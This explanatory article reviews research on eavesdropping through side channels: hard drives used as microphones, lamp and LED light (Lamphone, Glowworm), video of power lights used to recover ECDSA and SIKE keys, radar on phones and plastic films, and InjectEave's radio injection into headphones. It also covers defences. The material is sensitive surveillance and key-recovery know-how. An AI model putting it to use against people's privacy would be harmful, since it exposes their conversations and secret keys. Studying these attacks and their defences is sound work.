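According to Kwong's slides for *Hard Drive of Hearing*, the signal has steps of 1/4,096 of a track. That is about 0.05 nanometres, more than 20,000 times finer than a count from the mouse. The disk isn't better as a microphone by the same factor, because its own noise is so strong. Its platters spin slightly off-centre, its parts expand as they warm up, and turbulent air buffets the head.

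### What the disk picked up

Kwong and colleagues played recorded sentences through a loudspeaker at 75 to 90 dB near a single model of Seagate drive. They filtered out two bands of constant noise, at 1,900 and 8,000 Hz, and then silenced each narrow band of frequencies whenever its level fell below a threshold. The slides include transcriptions of four recovered sentences, including "Bribes fail where honest men work." On a speech-quality scale with a maximum of 4.5, speech recovered from the bare drive scored 1.4. Putting the drive in an external enclosure raised the score to 1.6, because the enclosure gave the sound a larger surface to push on.

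The researchers also played Iron Maiden's "The Trooper", and the music-recognition service Shazam identified it from the disk's signal. The song had to be played at 90 dB, which Hackaday's *Hackers Turn Hard Drive Into Microphone That Can Listen In* (2019) compared to a lawn mower. Shazam identified it only without the noise reduction, which damaged the patterns that Shazam matches. The recovered sound was extremely poor, but matching a recording against a catalogue takes much less information than transcribing unfamiliar speech.

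In *Hearing Check Failed*, Walker, Saini and colleagues (2022) repeated the test independently. They couldn't find the error signal on the exposed pins of any of their five drives, although one was the same model that Kwong and colleagues had used. Instead, they opened the drives and measured the head's movement with a laser vibrometer. The table shows the number of drives in which they found a trace of the speech.

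| Source and path | 60 dB | 70 dB | 85 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live voice through the air | 0 of 4 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Loudspeaker through the air | 0 of 3 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 2 |
| Loudspeaker on the same table | 0 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| Loudspeaker touching the drive | More than half of 4 | More than half of 5 | 2 of 2 |

The original model leaked speech through the air at 85 dB, which supports the 2019 result, but it did not do so at 70 dB. Speech that leaves a detectable trace may still be unintelligible. Google's speech recogniser identified no words correctly in any of the samples that Walker and colleagues gave it. For loudspeaker sound that travelled through the air, the automatic intelligibility score never exceeded 0.30, compared with 0.27 for live speech that left no detectable trace. Kwong reported a quality score of 1.4 for the bare drive, the same score that Walker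 and colleagues got from live speech. Scores this low are not evidence that a listener would understand anything.

Walker and colleagues argue that a real eavesdropper would do worse, because in their own tests they removed the drive's cover, aimed the sound at it from 30 centimetres away and used a very sensitive laser. Kwong's better result with an enclosure casts some doubt on whether removing the cover helped, since a casing can collect sound that a bare head would miss. The evidence against being able to eavesdrop on quiet live speech is still fairly strong, although it comes from one man's voice.

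### Who can read the error signal

A disk's error signal is much harder to obtain than a mouse's reports. The drive uses it internally and doesn't pass it to ordinary programs. Kwong and colleagues read it by tapping a debugging pin, which gave them eight of its sixteen bits. They argue that malicious firmware could read it without any wiring, and that someone with full control of a computer could install it. They recommend that manufacturers design drives to accept only digitally signed firmware, and that owners of existing drives mask speech with ultrasound.

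Ordinary software can still get a much cruder signal by timing the disk's reads and writes. Slashdot's *Researcher Turns HDD Into Rudimentary Microphone* describes how Alfredo Ortega detected nearby sounds from the delays they caused, since a disk can't read or write until strong vibration stops. Louder sound can also corrupt files and make computers restart, as Bolton, Rampazzi and colleagues (2018) showed in *Blue Note* using deliberate noise.

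Neither method works on a solid-state drive, which stores data in memory chips and accesses it electrically. It has no head to keep on track, so it produces no position error. In *Hard Disks as Microphones the Newest Privacy Intrusion Vector*, Handelman (2019) notes that solid-state drives can't be used as microphones.

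## Sound and secret keys from lamps and indicator lights

An eavesdropper who uses a mouse or a hard disk as a microphone has to get data out of the computer, but anyone who can see a lamp through a window can record its light. Ben Nassi of Ben-Gurion University of the Negev and his colleagues have shown three ways to extract information from such light. Lamphone recovers sound from a bulb that vibrates when sound hits it. Glowworm recovers sound from a loudspeaker's indicator light, which doesn't have to vibrate because its brightness varies with the loudspeaker's power use. Video-based cryptanalysis also reads indicator lights, but recovers the secret keys that a processor uses to sign or decrypt data.

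### Why a moving bulb changes the light

In *Lamphone*, Nassi, Pirutin and colleagues (2022) pointed a telescope with a 25-centimetre lens at a desk lamp. A photodiode on the telescope turned the light into a voltage, which a digitiser sampled 2,000 times a second, giving a Nyquist limit of 1,000 Hz. Each sample is a single number, the total light received, so the software has far less data to process than it would with high-speed video and can produce sound with little delay.

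The paper explains the signal by distance. Light from a small source weakens with the square of the distance r, so a small movement Δr changes the intensity I by

ΔI/I ≈ −2Δr/r.

When a bulb nine metres from a light sensor moves 27 micrometres closer, the light reaching the sensor increases by about six parts in a million. Figures from Nassi and colleagues imply that a 150 Hz tone at 70 dB moves the bulb this far. They found that the sensor's output fell by 0.1 volts per metre between seven and nine metres, so a movement of 27 micrometres changes the output by 2.7 microvolts. The digitiser could register this change because its steps were 0.6 microvolts.

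A swinging bulb also turns, which probably contributes to the change in light along with the change in distance. No bulb shines equally in all directions, so turning points a slightly brighter or dimmer part of its beam at the telescope. If the brightness changes by 1% per degree, a turn of a hundredth of a degree would change the light received by one part in 10,000, many times more than the change in distance does. This fraction stays the same as the telescope moves further away, whereas the effect of the bulb's change in distance shrinks.

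An earlier experiment supports the role of rotation. In the 2020 slides for *Lamphone*, Nassi reported that a diffuser over the bulb lowered the signal-to-noise ratio, and noted that one that spread the light perfectly evenly would have hidden the movement. Such a diffuser would hide the bulb's rotation but not a change in its distance from the sensor.

### How far the bulb moves

To measure the movement, Nassi and colleagues attached a gyroscope to the bottom of an unlit bulb and played tones from 150 to 350 Hz a few centimetres away. At 60 and 70 dB, the bulb turned by 2 to 35 thousandths of a degree. They converted these angles into movements of 17 to 55 micrometres. The 2020 slides give movements of 300 to 950 micrometres for a bulb hanging from a ceiling, at 70 to 115 dB.

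The gyroscope figures for the bulb's movement look too large. The chip bag in the visual microphone tests was much lighter than a bulb, yet it moved by less than 0.7 micrometres at 95 dB. Sound at 70 dB has a peak pressure of about 0.09 pascals, which puts a force of roughly 0.00014 newtons on a bulb 4.5 centimetres wide. That force would accelerate a 36-gram bulb by 0.004 m/s². At 150 Hz, the bulb would move about five nanometres in each direction, thousands of times less than the gyroscope figures. A flexible lamp arm could amplify the movement at its own resonance, but is unlikely to do so by that much at all five frequencies tested. The gyroscope figures may include more than the bulb's movement, since each is the difference between the highest and lowest of 700 readings, which also includes the gyroscope's own noise.

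The bulb moves so little that some of the signal might come from another source. A loudspeaker draws current in time with the sound, which could make a nearby lamp flicker through the mains. Nassi and colleagues tested for electrical effects by sounding an air horn, which has no electronics, five centimetres from the bulb. Its 518 Hz tone still appeared in the light. Other results also suggest that the signal comes from movement. With the same bulb, a lamp with a long swinging arm gave a stronger signal than lamps with short arms, and among LED bulbs of equal power, those that weighed less gave stronger signals.

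There is good evidence that a very loud sound can alter a lamp's light by shaking it. The evidence for speech is weaker, because an air horn is far louder than a voice and all the speech came from electric loudspeakers. A cleaner test would have someone talk beside the lamp with no loudspeaker switched on.

### What Lamphone recovered

The lamp flickers with the mains, so the raw signal contains strong tones at 100 Hz and its multiples. The software filters these out, along with any part of the voice at the same frequencies. It then removes everything below 100 Hz, reduces the noise by spectral subtraction and boosts the weaker frequencies. An electric fan one metre from the lamp disturbed only frequencies below about 120 Hz, and the room's other lights made almost no difference.

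In the main distance test, a loudspeaker played "We will make America great again!" at 75 dB, described in the paper as typical of a virtual meeting. The table shows how the recovered speech scored on the same kind of automatic intelligibility measure that Davis and colleagues used.

| Loudspeaker to bulb | Telescope at 15 metres | 25 metres | 35 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 centimetres | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
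| 50 centimetres | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

Nassi and colleagues describe the quality as fair up to 35 metres when the loudspeaker was 25 centimetres from the bulb, but only up to 15 metres when it was 50 centimetres away. They take their quality labels from a Wikipedia article, not from a listening test. The sentence was also a famous slogan, which a listener could recognise from its rhythm and a few vowels.

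The recovered sound lacked most of the higher frequencies. With the telescope ten metres away, the signal was more than 15 dB above the noise only up to about 400 Hz for the nearer loudspeaker position and 340 Hz for the further one. In the *Side Eye* experiments, recovered sound with frequencies up to 600 Hz was still too muffled for commercial speech recognisers to detect any speech.

The often-quoted distance of 25 metres comes from the 2020 version. Nassi and his colleagues put the telescope on a bridge and aimed it at a hanging bulb in an office, where a loudspeaker played the same slogan and two songs. Nobody on the bridge could hear the sound directly. According to the *Lamphone* project page, Google's speech recogniser transcribed the slogan accurately and Shazam identified the songs. The lamp and the electronics were different in the 35-metre test, so the two distances aren't directly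 comparable. For the longer distances in 2022, the researchers used a digitiser with almost a hundred times less noise than the one in their other desk-lamp tests.

At equal loudness, Lamphone recovered speech about as intelligibly as the visual microphone. Nassi and colleagues played the six sentences from the 2014 study at 95 dB, five centimetres from the bulb. Average intelligibility was 0.69 for Lamphone and 0.68 for the video. The paper's text gives Lamphone's lead as 0.1, but the scores it reports differ by 0.01. The video scored 17 dB higher on a measure of signal-to-noise ratio.

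Publicity for Lamphone claimed much more than these experiments showed. Americans for Ben-Gurion University's *Using Light Bulb Vibrations to Eavesdrop* describes listening from "hundreds of feet away" with less than $1,000 of equipment besides a laptop, and quotes Nassi as saying that "any sound in the room" can be recovered. The test at 35 metres (115 feet) used a loudspeaker within half a metre of the lamp. Conversation at 60 dB has less than a fifth of the sound pressure of the 75 dB recordings. Lamphone could in principle pick up a person speaking in the room, because the sound reaches the bulb through the air, but these experiments used only loudspeakers and the horn.

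Nassi forecast in 2020 that researchers would turn Lamphone into a real threat to privacy by 2026. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *We Can Hear You with mmWave Radar!*, still cite 35 metres as Lamphone's range. They chose radar for their own system partly because optical methods cannot work through an opaque barrier. They did not replicate Lamphone, and their system too recovers only speech played by a loudspeaker.

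### Glowworm and the supply voltage

Many devices have a small LED that shows the power is on. Designers often connect it directly to the device's power line, so its brightness follows the supply voltage. In *Glowworm Attack* (2021), Nassi, Pirutin and colleagues used these changes in brightness to recover speech from a loudspeaker's indicator light.

When the sound gets louder, the loudspeaker's amplifier draws more current. SoS-VO's *New 'Glowworm Attack' Recovers Audio From Devices' Power LEDs* traces the flicker to the voltage changes this causes. The wiring and power supply have some resistance, so the voltage falls as the current rises. For illustration, suppose that resistance is 0.1 ohms and the amplifier draws an extra 0.1 amps. The voltage then drops by 10 millivolts. If the LED needs 2 volts and is connected to a 5-volt supply through a 1,000-ohm resistor, its current is

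(5 − 2)/1,000 amps, or 3 milliamps.

The drop lowers this current by 10 microamps, which dims the light by about a third of a percent. That is too little to see, but proportionally much larger than the changes calculated for a moving bulb. This would help explain how an eavesdropper can recover speech from a tiny LED from as far away as with a desk lamp.

Glowworm uses much the same equipment as Lamphone, with a photodiode attached to what Cyber@BGU's *New Glowworm attack recovers audio from devices' power LEDs* calls a simple optical telescope. Nassi and colleagues report good intelligibility at 15 metres and fair intelligibility at 35. The summary on their project page gives 25 metres, one of the distances in between for which they provide recordings. About half the devices they analysed leaked audio this way, including models from Google, Logitech, JBL and Sony. They chose the devices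 themselves, so this doesn't show that half of all loudspeakers do.

The leak can also spread to other equipment. Nassi and colleagues recovered speech from the light on a TP-Link USB hub, which neither makes sound nor moves in response to it. A loudspeaker that draws power through the hub also changes the voltage at the hub's light.

Glowworm recovers only what the loudspeaker plays. During a video call, an eavesdropper could recover the speech of the people at the other end but not that of the person in the room, whose voice doesn't pass through the amplifier. Volume matters because a higher setting makes the amplifier draw more current. The sound pressure at the light has no effect, so soundproofing the room would not help while the light remained visible from outside.

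According to the project page, Glowworm can't use a video camera because cameras record too few frames per second. Within two years, Nassi and another group of colleagues found a way around that limit, but they used it to recover secret keys rather than speech.

### Secret keys from video of a power light

A processor uses different amounts of power for different operations, so a record of its power use contains clues to the data it is handling. Researchers have used such clues to break encryption for decades. MIT CSAIL's *Extracting Secret Keys from a Device's Power LED Using COTS Video Cameras* dates the first published attack based on timing to 1996 and the first based on power use to 1998. These attacks usually require an oscilloscope, a probe or a radio receiver close to the device. In *Video-Based Cryptanalysis* (2023), Nassi, Iluz and colleagues used an ordinary camera instead.

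Nassi and colleagues zoomed in until the device's power light filled the picture. The rolling shutter of an iPhone 13 Pro Max then gave about 60,000 measurements of the light a second instead of 60. They measured the gap between frames on a Samsung phone by filming an LED that switched on or off every 250 microseconds. One frame showed 39 changes, so it had taken 9.75 milliseconds to record, which left a gap of 6.9 milliseconds before the next frame.

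In one demonstration, researchers recovered a 256-bit key from a smart card. An internet-connected security camera 16 metres away filmed the power light on the card reader, which changed colour when the card performed a cryptographic operation. Hackread reports that the attack needed a direct view of the light and 65 minutes of recording.

The card used ECDSA, a common method for digital signatures. To sign a message, it chooses a new random number k and calculates

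s = (h + r × d)/k mod n,

where d is the secret key, h a number derived from the message, r a number derived from k, and n a fixed public number. "Mod n" means that the arithmetic wraps around at n, as hours do on a clock. Anyone can learn h, r, s and n, so k is all that protects the key. An eavesdropper who discovered k for just one signature could calculate

d = (s × k − h)/r mod n.

The card's software had a known flaw, called Minerva, that made it finish signing sooner when k began with zeros in binary. A short signing time therefore shows that k is smaller than usual. This narrows down d only slightly, but an attacker who times enough signatures can combine them to calculate the whole key.

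The method depends on precise timing. If a signature takes 100 milliseconds and the software processes the 256 bits of k one at a time, each bit takes about 0.4 milliseconds. Whole frames, 16.7 milliseconds apart, are too far apart to show a one-bit difference, but rows are only a few hundredths of a millisecond apart, which is close enough. The attacker cannot accurately time a signature that starts or ends in the gap between frames. With the gaps measured on the Samsung phone, the start and end would both be visible for only about a third of signatures, so the attacker would have to record more of them.

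In the other demonstration, Nassi and colleagues recovered a 378-bit key for SIKE, an encryption method, from a Samsung Galaxy S8 charging from a USB hub. They filmed the power light of loudspeakers connected to the same hub with an iPhone. The attack relied on Hertzbleed, another published weakness. The attacker sends the phone specially constructed messages. Depending on one bit of the key, these may make the calculation fill up with zeros, which takes less power. Repeating this for each bit reveals the key.

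The 60,000 measurements a second may have contributed little to that result. When a light dims slightly, a single row of the image is too noisy, so Nassi and colleagues mostly averaged each whole frame into one number. Averaging reduces the rate to 60 measurements a second, which is enough if the attacker can keep the phone repeating the same calculation.

Both demonstrations therefore needed vulnerable cryptographic software as well as a vulnerable light. The attack on the phone also requires someone to hold a camera close to the light. For the attack on the smart card, the attacker has to take control of a nearby camera with optical zoom, and the light has to change colour clearly enough to see from a distance. Ordinary footage of a room would contain much less information. If the light covered 10 of a picture's 1,080 rows, the camera would measure it in less than 1% of each frame's rows.

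### Capacitors, tape and curtains

Hackread mentions adding capacitors and covering the light with black tape as remedies for power lights that leak signals. A capacitor stores charge and releases it when the voltage drops, which smooths out fast changes. Together with a resistor, it weakens fluctuations above a frequency of 1/(2πRC), where R is the resistance and C the capacitance. With 1,000 ohms and 10 microfarads, this is about 16 Hz. A 200 Hz fluctuation from a voice is then more than 12 times weaker when it reaches the LED, and a 1,000 Hz one is about 63 times weaker.

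A capacitor of this size would protect speech fairly well, but slower changes still get through, so it would do little against an attacker who can keep a phone in a low-power state for a second or more. It might also fail to protect a card reader whose light changes colour during an operation, because smoothing the change would make its timing less precise without hiding it.

Opaque tape blocks the light completely, but only on the device it covers. The phone's key leaked through a loudspeaker's light, so the owner would have had to cover the lights on every device connected to the same hub. Tape also doesn't stop the voltage from varying, so someone with a probe on the power line could still measure it.

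Neither remedy suits a desk lamp, because the bulb has to shine and its movement is unrelated to the power supply. Nassi and colleagues recommend curtains, a different kind of lamp, or a room without windows for sensitive conversations. Curtains would also stop anyone outside from reading an indicator light, but a camera inside the room could still record it.

Software can protect secret keys more thoroughly. If signing takes the same time for every value of k, an attacker can't learn anything about k by timing it, whether with a camera or an oscilloscope. Fixing the leak in SIKE would no longer be worth the effort, because mathematicians broke the method itself in 2022 without using a side channel.

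## Radio signals: an evolved circuit, a radar and headphone wires

A curtain stops an eavesdropper from watching a lamp, but radio waves pass through curtains and most walls. A changing current in any piece of metal sends out a radio wave, and a passing radio wave drives a small current in any metal it meets. Every cable and circuit track is therefore an antenna that both transmits and receives, though usually poorly.

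How well a wire works as an antenna depends on its length compared with the wavelength. A radio wave at 1,000 Hz is 300 kilometres long, so a one-metre headphone cable carrying a 1,000 Hz tone radiates almost nothing. When a wire is much shorter than the wavelength, the power it radiates rises with the square of the frequency, so the same current at 10 MHz would radiate about 100 million times as much power. Currents inside computers change millions of times a second, so computers emit weak radio signals. In one laboratory, an automated search for an oscillator circuit instead produced a circuit that received those signals from nearby computers.

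### The evolved radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a search for electronic circuits using an evolutionary algorithm. Such an algorithm tests a population of random designs, keeps the best and combines parts of them to make the next generation. This one tested each design as real hardware, on a board that Layzell had built for the purpose. The board had a triangular grid of electronic switches that could connect the components plugged into it in any combination. A desktop computer set the switches for each design in less than a millisecond, waited five milliseconds for the measuring equipment to settle, and scored the output.

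The goal was to make ten transistors oscillate 25,000 times a second. Engineers normally set an oscillator's frequency with a resistor and a capacitor, but large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip, so Layzell left them out. Transistors alone oscillate only under precise conditions, which random wiring almost never meets. To give the search somewhere to start, he also rewarded the strength of any output, even noise. The score was

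fitness = a + k × (f_min/f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|),

where a and f are the average amplitude and frequency over 20 samples taken 0.1 milliseconds apart, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of the 20 frequencies, and f_target is 25,000 Hz. The constant k converts frequency to volts, with 3 volts at the target. A steady output at 25,000 Hz thus earned 3 for its frequency, and a steady one at 20,000 Hz earned 2.4. An output that wandered between 20,000 and 30,000 Hz earned only 2, even if its average was exactly right. At 60 Hz or below, a design scored only a, so that hum from the 50 Hz mains would not count as oscillation.

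Ten of the 20 runs produced a working oscillator within 1% of the target. Some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. On an oscilloscope, their output was only 10 to 50 millivolts and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. The circuits scored well because each test sampled the output over only two milliseconds, and the signals were steady enough for that long.

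A radio receiver needs an antenna and an input that draws almost no current from it. The circuits used parts of the board that nobody had intended as components for both. The printed copper tracks acted as the antenna and led to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms. The experimenters confirmed the high resistance by bringing a hand close to the circuit. The output voltage rose and stayed high until they earthed the person. Only an input with a very high resistance can respond to a nearby charge without quickly draining it.

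The hand test shows that the circuits had a sensitive input, but not where the signal came from. The computers are a likely but unproven source, because Bird and Layzell report no test with them switched off. The circuits also extracted no information from the signals and only passed on a wave that scored well. Still, the search produced circuits that used radio as an input and an antenna as a part, though nobody had listed either as an option.

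### Physics that nobody had modelled

Other circuits from the same line of work depended on their surroundings. Some of Layzell's earlier circuits stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope used to measure them. They had been using its 10-megohm input as a connection to ground, and a simulation with a resistor in place of the oscilloscope worked. Despite good power supplies and extensive filtering, some evolved oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench from the mains.

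The soldering iron affected a circuit only while it was already running. If the computer set up the circuit again, the circuit worked with the iron on or off, but it failed if the computer set the switches in a different order. Bird and Layzell suspect that the circuit needed some initial condition, such as a stored charge, that only the original order produced. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones also changed the frequency of a typical oscillator by as much as 30%.

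Adrian Thompson, also at the University of Sussex, had seen an earlier sign of this in 1996. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997), Thompson applied evolution directly to a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic cells can be rewired by software. The circuit had to tell a 1,000 Hz square wave from a 10,000 Hz one. A conventional design would use a timer or a counter, but the evolved circuit had neither. Designers normally rule out feedback loops and reliance on slight delays inside the chip, but the circuit used both, according to Bird and Layzell, who reported that the delays varied with the input frequency, possibly because of stray capacitance.

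Thompson's final circuit occupied a 10-by-10 grid of cells. Some cells had no connection to the working part, but holding them at a constant value changed how well the circuit performed. They presumably affected their neighbours through the silicon or the shared power supply. Thompson's circuit used physical effects inside the chip, while the evolved radio also used the room around it.

Bird and Layzell knew of only one earlier device that had similarly built its own sensor. In 1958 the cybernetician Gordon Pask put platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and passed a limited current between them. Iron threads grew where the current was strongest and dissolved where it stopped. Vibration affected their growth, and Pask supplied more current whenever the device's behaviour improved. After about half a day, the device could distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one.

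Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could hardly have produced the same result, because its programmer has to specify every way in which the surroundings can affect the circuit. When they simulated the evolved oscillators with all the stray capacitance they expected the hardware to have, the simulated circuits did not oscillate. The search could find a new sensor because it controlled real wiring and could test many designs. A program that only analyses recorded data has no such control, so it can't turn a circuit board into an antenna.

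### Reading screens and microphones by radio

People also use stray radio signals deliberately to read what a device is doing. In *Electromagnetic Radiation from Video Display Units* (1985), Wim van Eck described how to reconstruct a display's picture from its radio emissions. A display of 640 by 480 pixels that redraws the picture 60 times a second draws about 18 million pixels a second. Sharp edges, such as those of letters, make the signal change quickly, and the wiring radiates these fast changes fairly well. The display draws its pixels in a fixed order, so a receiver that matches its timing can put the changes back in their places on the screen. If the page is still, averaging the 60 repeats received in one second improves the signal-to-noise ratio by up to 18 dB.

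Digital microphones can leak in a similar way. Many of them represent sound as a rapid stream of pulses, with more pulses where the sound wave is high and fewer where it is low. The sound may be at 1,000 Hz, but the pulses come at millions a second, a rate at which a short wire radiates much better. Onishi, Bhupathiraju and colleagues eavesdropped on such microphones in *Sound of Interference* and found that a cheap antenna made of copper tape worked about as well as their other equipment. They propose randomising the timing of the pulses as a defence.

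Both methods are passive because the target already radiates at a useful frequency. The analogue signal that drives a headphone or a phone's ear speaker does not radiate at such a frequency, so researchers have used active methods, in which they transmit a radio wave and study what comes back.

### Measuring an earpiece with radar

Basak, Padarthi and Gowda (2024), in *mmWave-Whisper*, aimed a commercial radar at the back of a phone during a call. The radar operates at 77 to 81 GHz, where the wavelength is about 3.8 millimetres. It sends out short chirps, each of which rises steadily in frequency. By the time an echo returns, the radar is transmitting at a slightly higher frequency, and the difference gives the distance:

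f₀ = 2Sd/c,

where S is how fast the chirp's frequency rises, d the distance and c the speed of light. A chirp that covers the full 4 GHz can separate objects about four centimetres apart. This is enough to pick out the phone from a wall behind it, but far too coarse to detect a vibration.

The vibration appears in the phase of the phone's echo, which is

φ = 4πd/λ,

where λ is the wavelength. The factor is 4π rather than 2π because the wave travels to the phone and back. Basak and colleagues put the earpiece's vibrations at about seven micrometres, which would shift the phase by 1.3 degrees. Every chirp gives one measurement of phase, so the number of chirps per second is the sampling rate, 4,000 Hz in this system.

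The back of the phone can hardly have moved by seven micrometres at speech frequencies. At 300 Hz, a movement of seven micrometres either way means a peak acceleration of about 25 m/s². In the *Speechless* tests, a very loud loudspeaker on the same table changed a phone's accelerometer readings by at most 7.1 m/s². The seven micrometres may be the movement of the earpiece itself, with the case moving much less. The radar signal was weak, with a signal-to-noise ratio usually below 5 dB and little content above 1,500 Hz.

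The researchers adapted OpenAI's Whisper to transcribe the radar recordings. They trained it first on 460 hours of imitation radar recordings, made by removing the high frequencies from audiobooks and adding noise, and then on 772 real recordings. Word accuracy was 44.7% on 1,042 test recordings made 25 to 125 centimetres from the phone. None of the speakers or sentences in the test had appeared in training.

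As with the motion-sensor transcripts, fluent text can be wrong. The system turned "he had broken into her courtyard" into "he had broken into the straight line". This scores 50%, but a reader would have no reason to doubt the ending and would miss the most important detail, the courtyard.

The better-known result came a year later, when Basak and Gowda (2025), in *Wireless-Tap*, tested the approach on several phone models with a 10,000-word vocabulary. Word accuracy reached 59.25% at 50 centimetres but fell to 2% at three metres, which is too low to show that anyone could follow the conversation. New Atlas' *Radar can eavesdrop on your phone just by picking up internal vibrations* gives both figures.

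The steep decline is expected, because a radar wave spreads out on its way to the phone and again on its way back, so the power of the echo falls with the fourth power of the distance. Increasing the distance from 50 centimetres to three metres weakens the echo by about 31 dB. Basak and Gowda also tested people holding a phone to their ear, which adds hand and head movements much larger than the vibration. Those movements are slower than speech, so a filter can remove part of them.

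### A plastic film as the target

The end-to-end system that Han and colleagues described in late 2025 produces much clearer speech, but it has an easier target. Someone first has to place a thin plastic film near a loudspeaker, and the radar measures the film instead of a phone. Han and colleagues model the film as a mass on a damped spring:

X = F/√((k − mω²)² + (cω)²),

where X is the size of the movement, F the force of the sound, k the stiffness, m the mass, c the damping and ω the frequency multiplied by 2π. Well above the film's natural frequency, the movement is roughly F/(mω²), so halving the mass doubles it. Their aluminium-coated film had a third of the mass of the tinfoil they compared it with, and it preserved more of the high frequencies. Its metal coating also reflects radar well. Manufacturers use the same material for snack bags, so a room might already contain a suitable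 target.

The film hung half a metre from the loudspeaker and a metre and a half from the radar, and the speech played at 75 dB. The radar sent 8,000 chirps a second. Doubling that rate made the recording worse, because each chirp had to be shorter and so measured distance less precisely. The radar could also pick up the film's vibrations through a glass wall, but with more noise at high frequencies.

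A neural network then cleaned up the signal, raising its average intelligibility score from 0.43 to 0.80. Twenty volunteers rated the sound quality of the result 4.14 out of 5. That rating doesn't measure whether the words are correct, and Han and colleagues say their network fills in missing detail from what it has learned. The network did work well on new voices, with an output signal-to-noise ratio of 8.4 dB for people absent from the training data, compared with 9.4 dB for people in it.

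### How InjectEave makes headphones transmit

Radar still depends on something moving, but InjectEave reads the electrical signal itself. Yan, Shao and colleagues (2026) presented it at the USENIX Security conference in *Injected and Leaked*. The eavesdropper transmits a steady radio wave, called a carrier, at a frequency that the target's wiring receives well. The carrier enters the circuit and mixes with the audio signal, and the same wiring radiates the mixture.

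The mixing comes from the same nonlinearity that lets a microphone turn ultrasonic tones into audible sound. If the input is the sum of the audio V_s and the carrier V_c, the squared term in the output is

α(V_s + V_c)² = αV_s² + αV_c² + 2αV_sV_c,

where α measures how nonlinear the part is. The last term multiplies the audio by the carrier. For a 2,000 Hz tone and a 942 MHz carrier, this product consists of two radio waves, at 942.002 and 941.998 MHz. Both lie in the range where the wiring works well as an antenna. An eavesdropper can tune a receiver to 942 MHz and recover the tone, much as an AM radio recovers music from a broadcast.

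Yan and colleagues tested this explanation on four common types of component. They found no trace of the test signals when they searched from 0 to 2 GHz without a carrier, but the signals appeared when they used one. When they replaced the components with plain resistors, which are linear, the leak disappeared. One component, a digitiser that takes only 860 samples a second, leaked frequencies far above its Nyquist limit, so the mixing must happen before sampling.

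The product grows with V_c, so transmitting a stronger carrier produces a stronger leak. Higher-order terms add false harmonics, which overlap with the real harmonics of a voice. Yan and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated examples to remove the false harmonics. On recordings from one pair of headphones, the network raised intelligibility from 0.58 to 0.72.

### Eleven devices and thirty metres

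The reported total of 11 devices includes one model of Sony headphones twice, once with each of two laptops. The best carrier frequency differed between the laptops, which suggests that the laptop's amplifier does the mixing and the headphone cable acts mainly as the antenna.

| Devices | Number tested | Part that mixes the signals | Maximum range (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wired headphones | 3 | Amplifier | 1–5 |
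| Wireless headphones | 3 | Amplifier | 4–6 |
| Desk phone | 1 | Amplifier and digitiser | 3 |
| Fans | 2 | Switch that drives the motor | 4–6 |
| Lamps | 2 | Power converter | 3 |

For the audio devices, these ranges are the farthest distances at which the receiver detected a steady 2,000 Hz tone in at least five of 30 attempts. Speech is much harder to recover. One pair of wireless headphones had a maximum range of six metres by this test, but word accuracy was only 4.4% at five metres. At 50 centimetres, it was 93.7% with the receiving antenna at the best angle and 50.5% at the worst. The project page, InjectEave's *A New Class of Injection-Induced EM Side Channels*, shows a six-metre outdoor demonstration with the equipment hidden behind bushes but doesn't give its word accuracy.

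Walls made less difference than distance. Concrete reduced the headphones' signal by 5.8 dB but lowered word accuracy by only 3%. In a separate demonstration, Yan and colleagues recovered synthetic speech from headphones just over a metre away, through a 30-centimetre concrete wall.

For the 30-metre result, the researchers added a $415 amplifier that raised the transmitted power from 63 milliwatts to 10 watts, about 160 times as much. Under the paper's formula, range grows with the fourth root of power, so the amplifier should extend a range of six metres to about 21. Signals in the distance tests weakened more slowly than the formula assumes, which may explain the additional range. The paper describes the speech at 30 metres as intelligible but gives no word accuracy. TechRadar's *Researchers can make headphones leak audio through a wall* also distinguishes between detecting a tone and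 understanding speech.

An eavesdropper also needs to know the target's model and find its best frequency beforehand on a similar device. One frequency worked for all three pairs of the same headphones, so testing one pair may be enough to prepare for any pair of that model.

InjectEave mostly reveals what someone hears rather than what they say, because a headphone signal is 1 to 2 volts and a microphone produces only 1 to 10 millivolts. Even with the two test microphones at full gain, the range was about 30 centimetres. Fans and lamps leak much simpler information, such as the fan's speed or the lamp's brightness, from which an eavesdropper might guess whether anyone is at home or asleep. The fan's setting could still be read every time at five metres, where speech from the headphones had almost vanished.

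Encrypting a call or a wireless link doesn't help, because the headphones must decode the sound before playing it. Yan and colleagues found that twisting the two wires of a loudspeaker cable together weakened the leak by 10.7 dB, because the carrier then induces nearly opposite voltages in successive twists. By their formula, that would cut the range almost in half. Shielding and filters also help, although a more powerful transmitter can make up for some of the loss.

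### What transmitting gains and costs

With a passive method, the target determines the strength and frequency of the signal. The eavesdropper can move closer, use a better antenna or average for longer, though averaging does little for speech. Yan and colleagues cite ranges of 0.5 to 1.5 metres for earlier passive systems. An eavesdropper who transmits a carrier can choose a frequency that suits the target's wiring and increase the power until the returned signal is strong enough.

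A passive receiver gets a quarter of the power when it moves twice as far from a target that radiates in all directions. With radar or InjectEave, the wave weakens on the way out and on the way back, so doubling the range takes 16 times the transmitted power. A laser microphone avoids much of the outward loss because its beam stays narrow, but it needs a clear line of sight.

An attacker can strengthen the returning signal by planting something in the room. Han and colleagues' film does this, as does the battery-free tag in *RadEar* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026). A radio reader outside the room picks up speech from the tag through a wall. TechRadar traces the idea to "The Thing", a Soviet listening device given to the American ambassador in Moscow in 1945, which also drew its power from a radio beam. InjectEave needs nothing in the room except the victim's own electronics.

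Transmitting can also reveal an eavesdropper, because InjectEave works only while its carrier is on. The wearer is unlikely to notice, since the carrier barely changed the headphones' sound even when the antenna was right beside them. But a radio monitor could detect the carrier, and Yan and colleagues suggest building such monitors into devices. They also used a transmitter to put false speech into a call. They recovered a caller's voice from the desk phone, cloned it, and sent the fake speech through a 20-centimetre wall into the listener's headset, using the full 10 watts.

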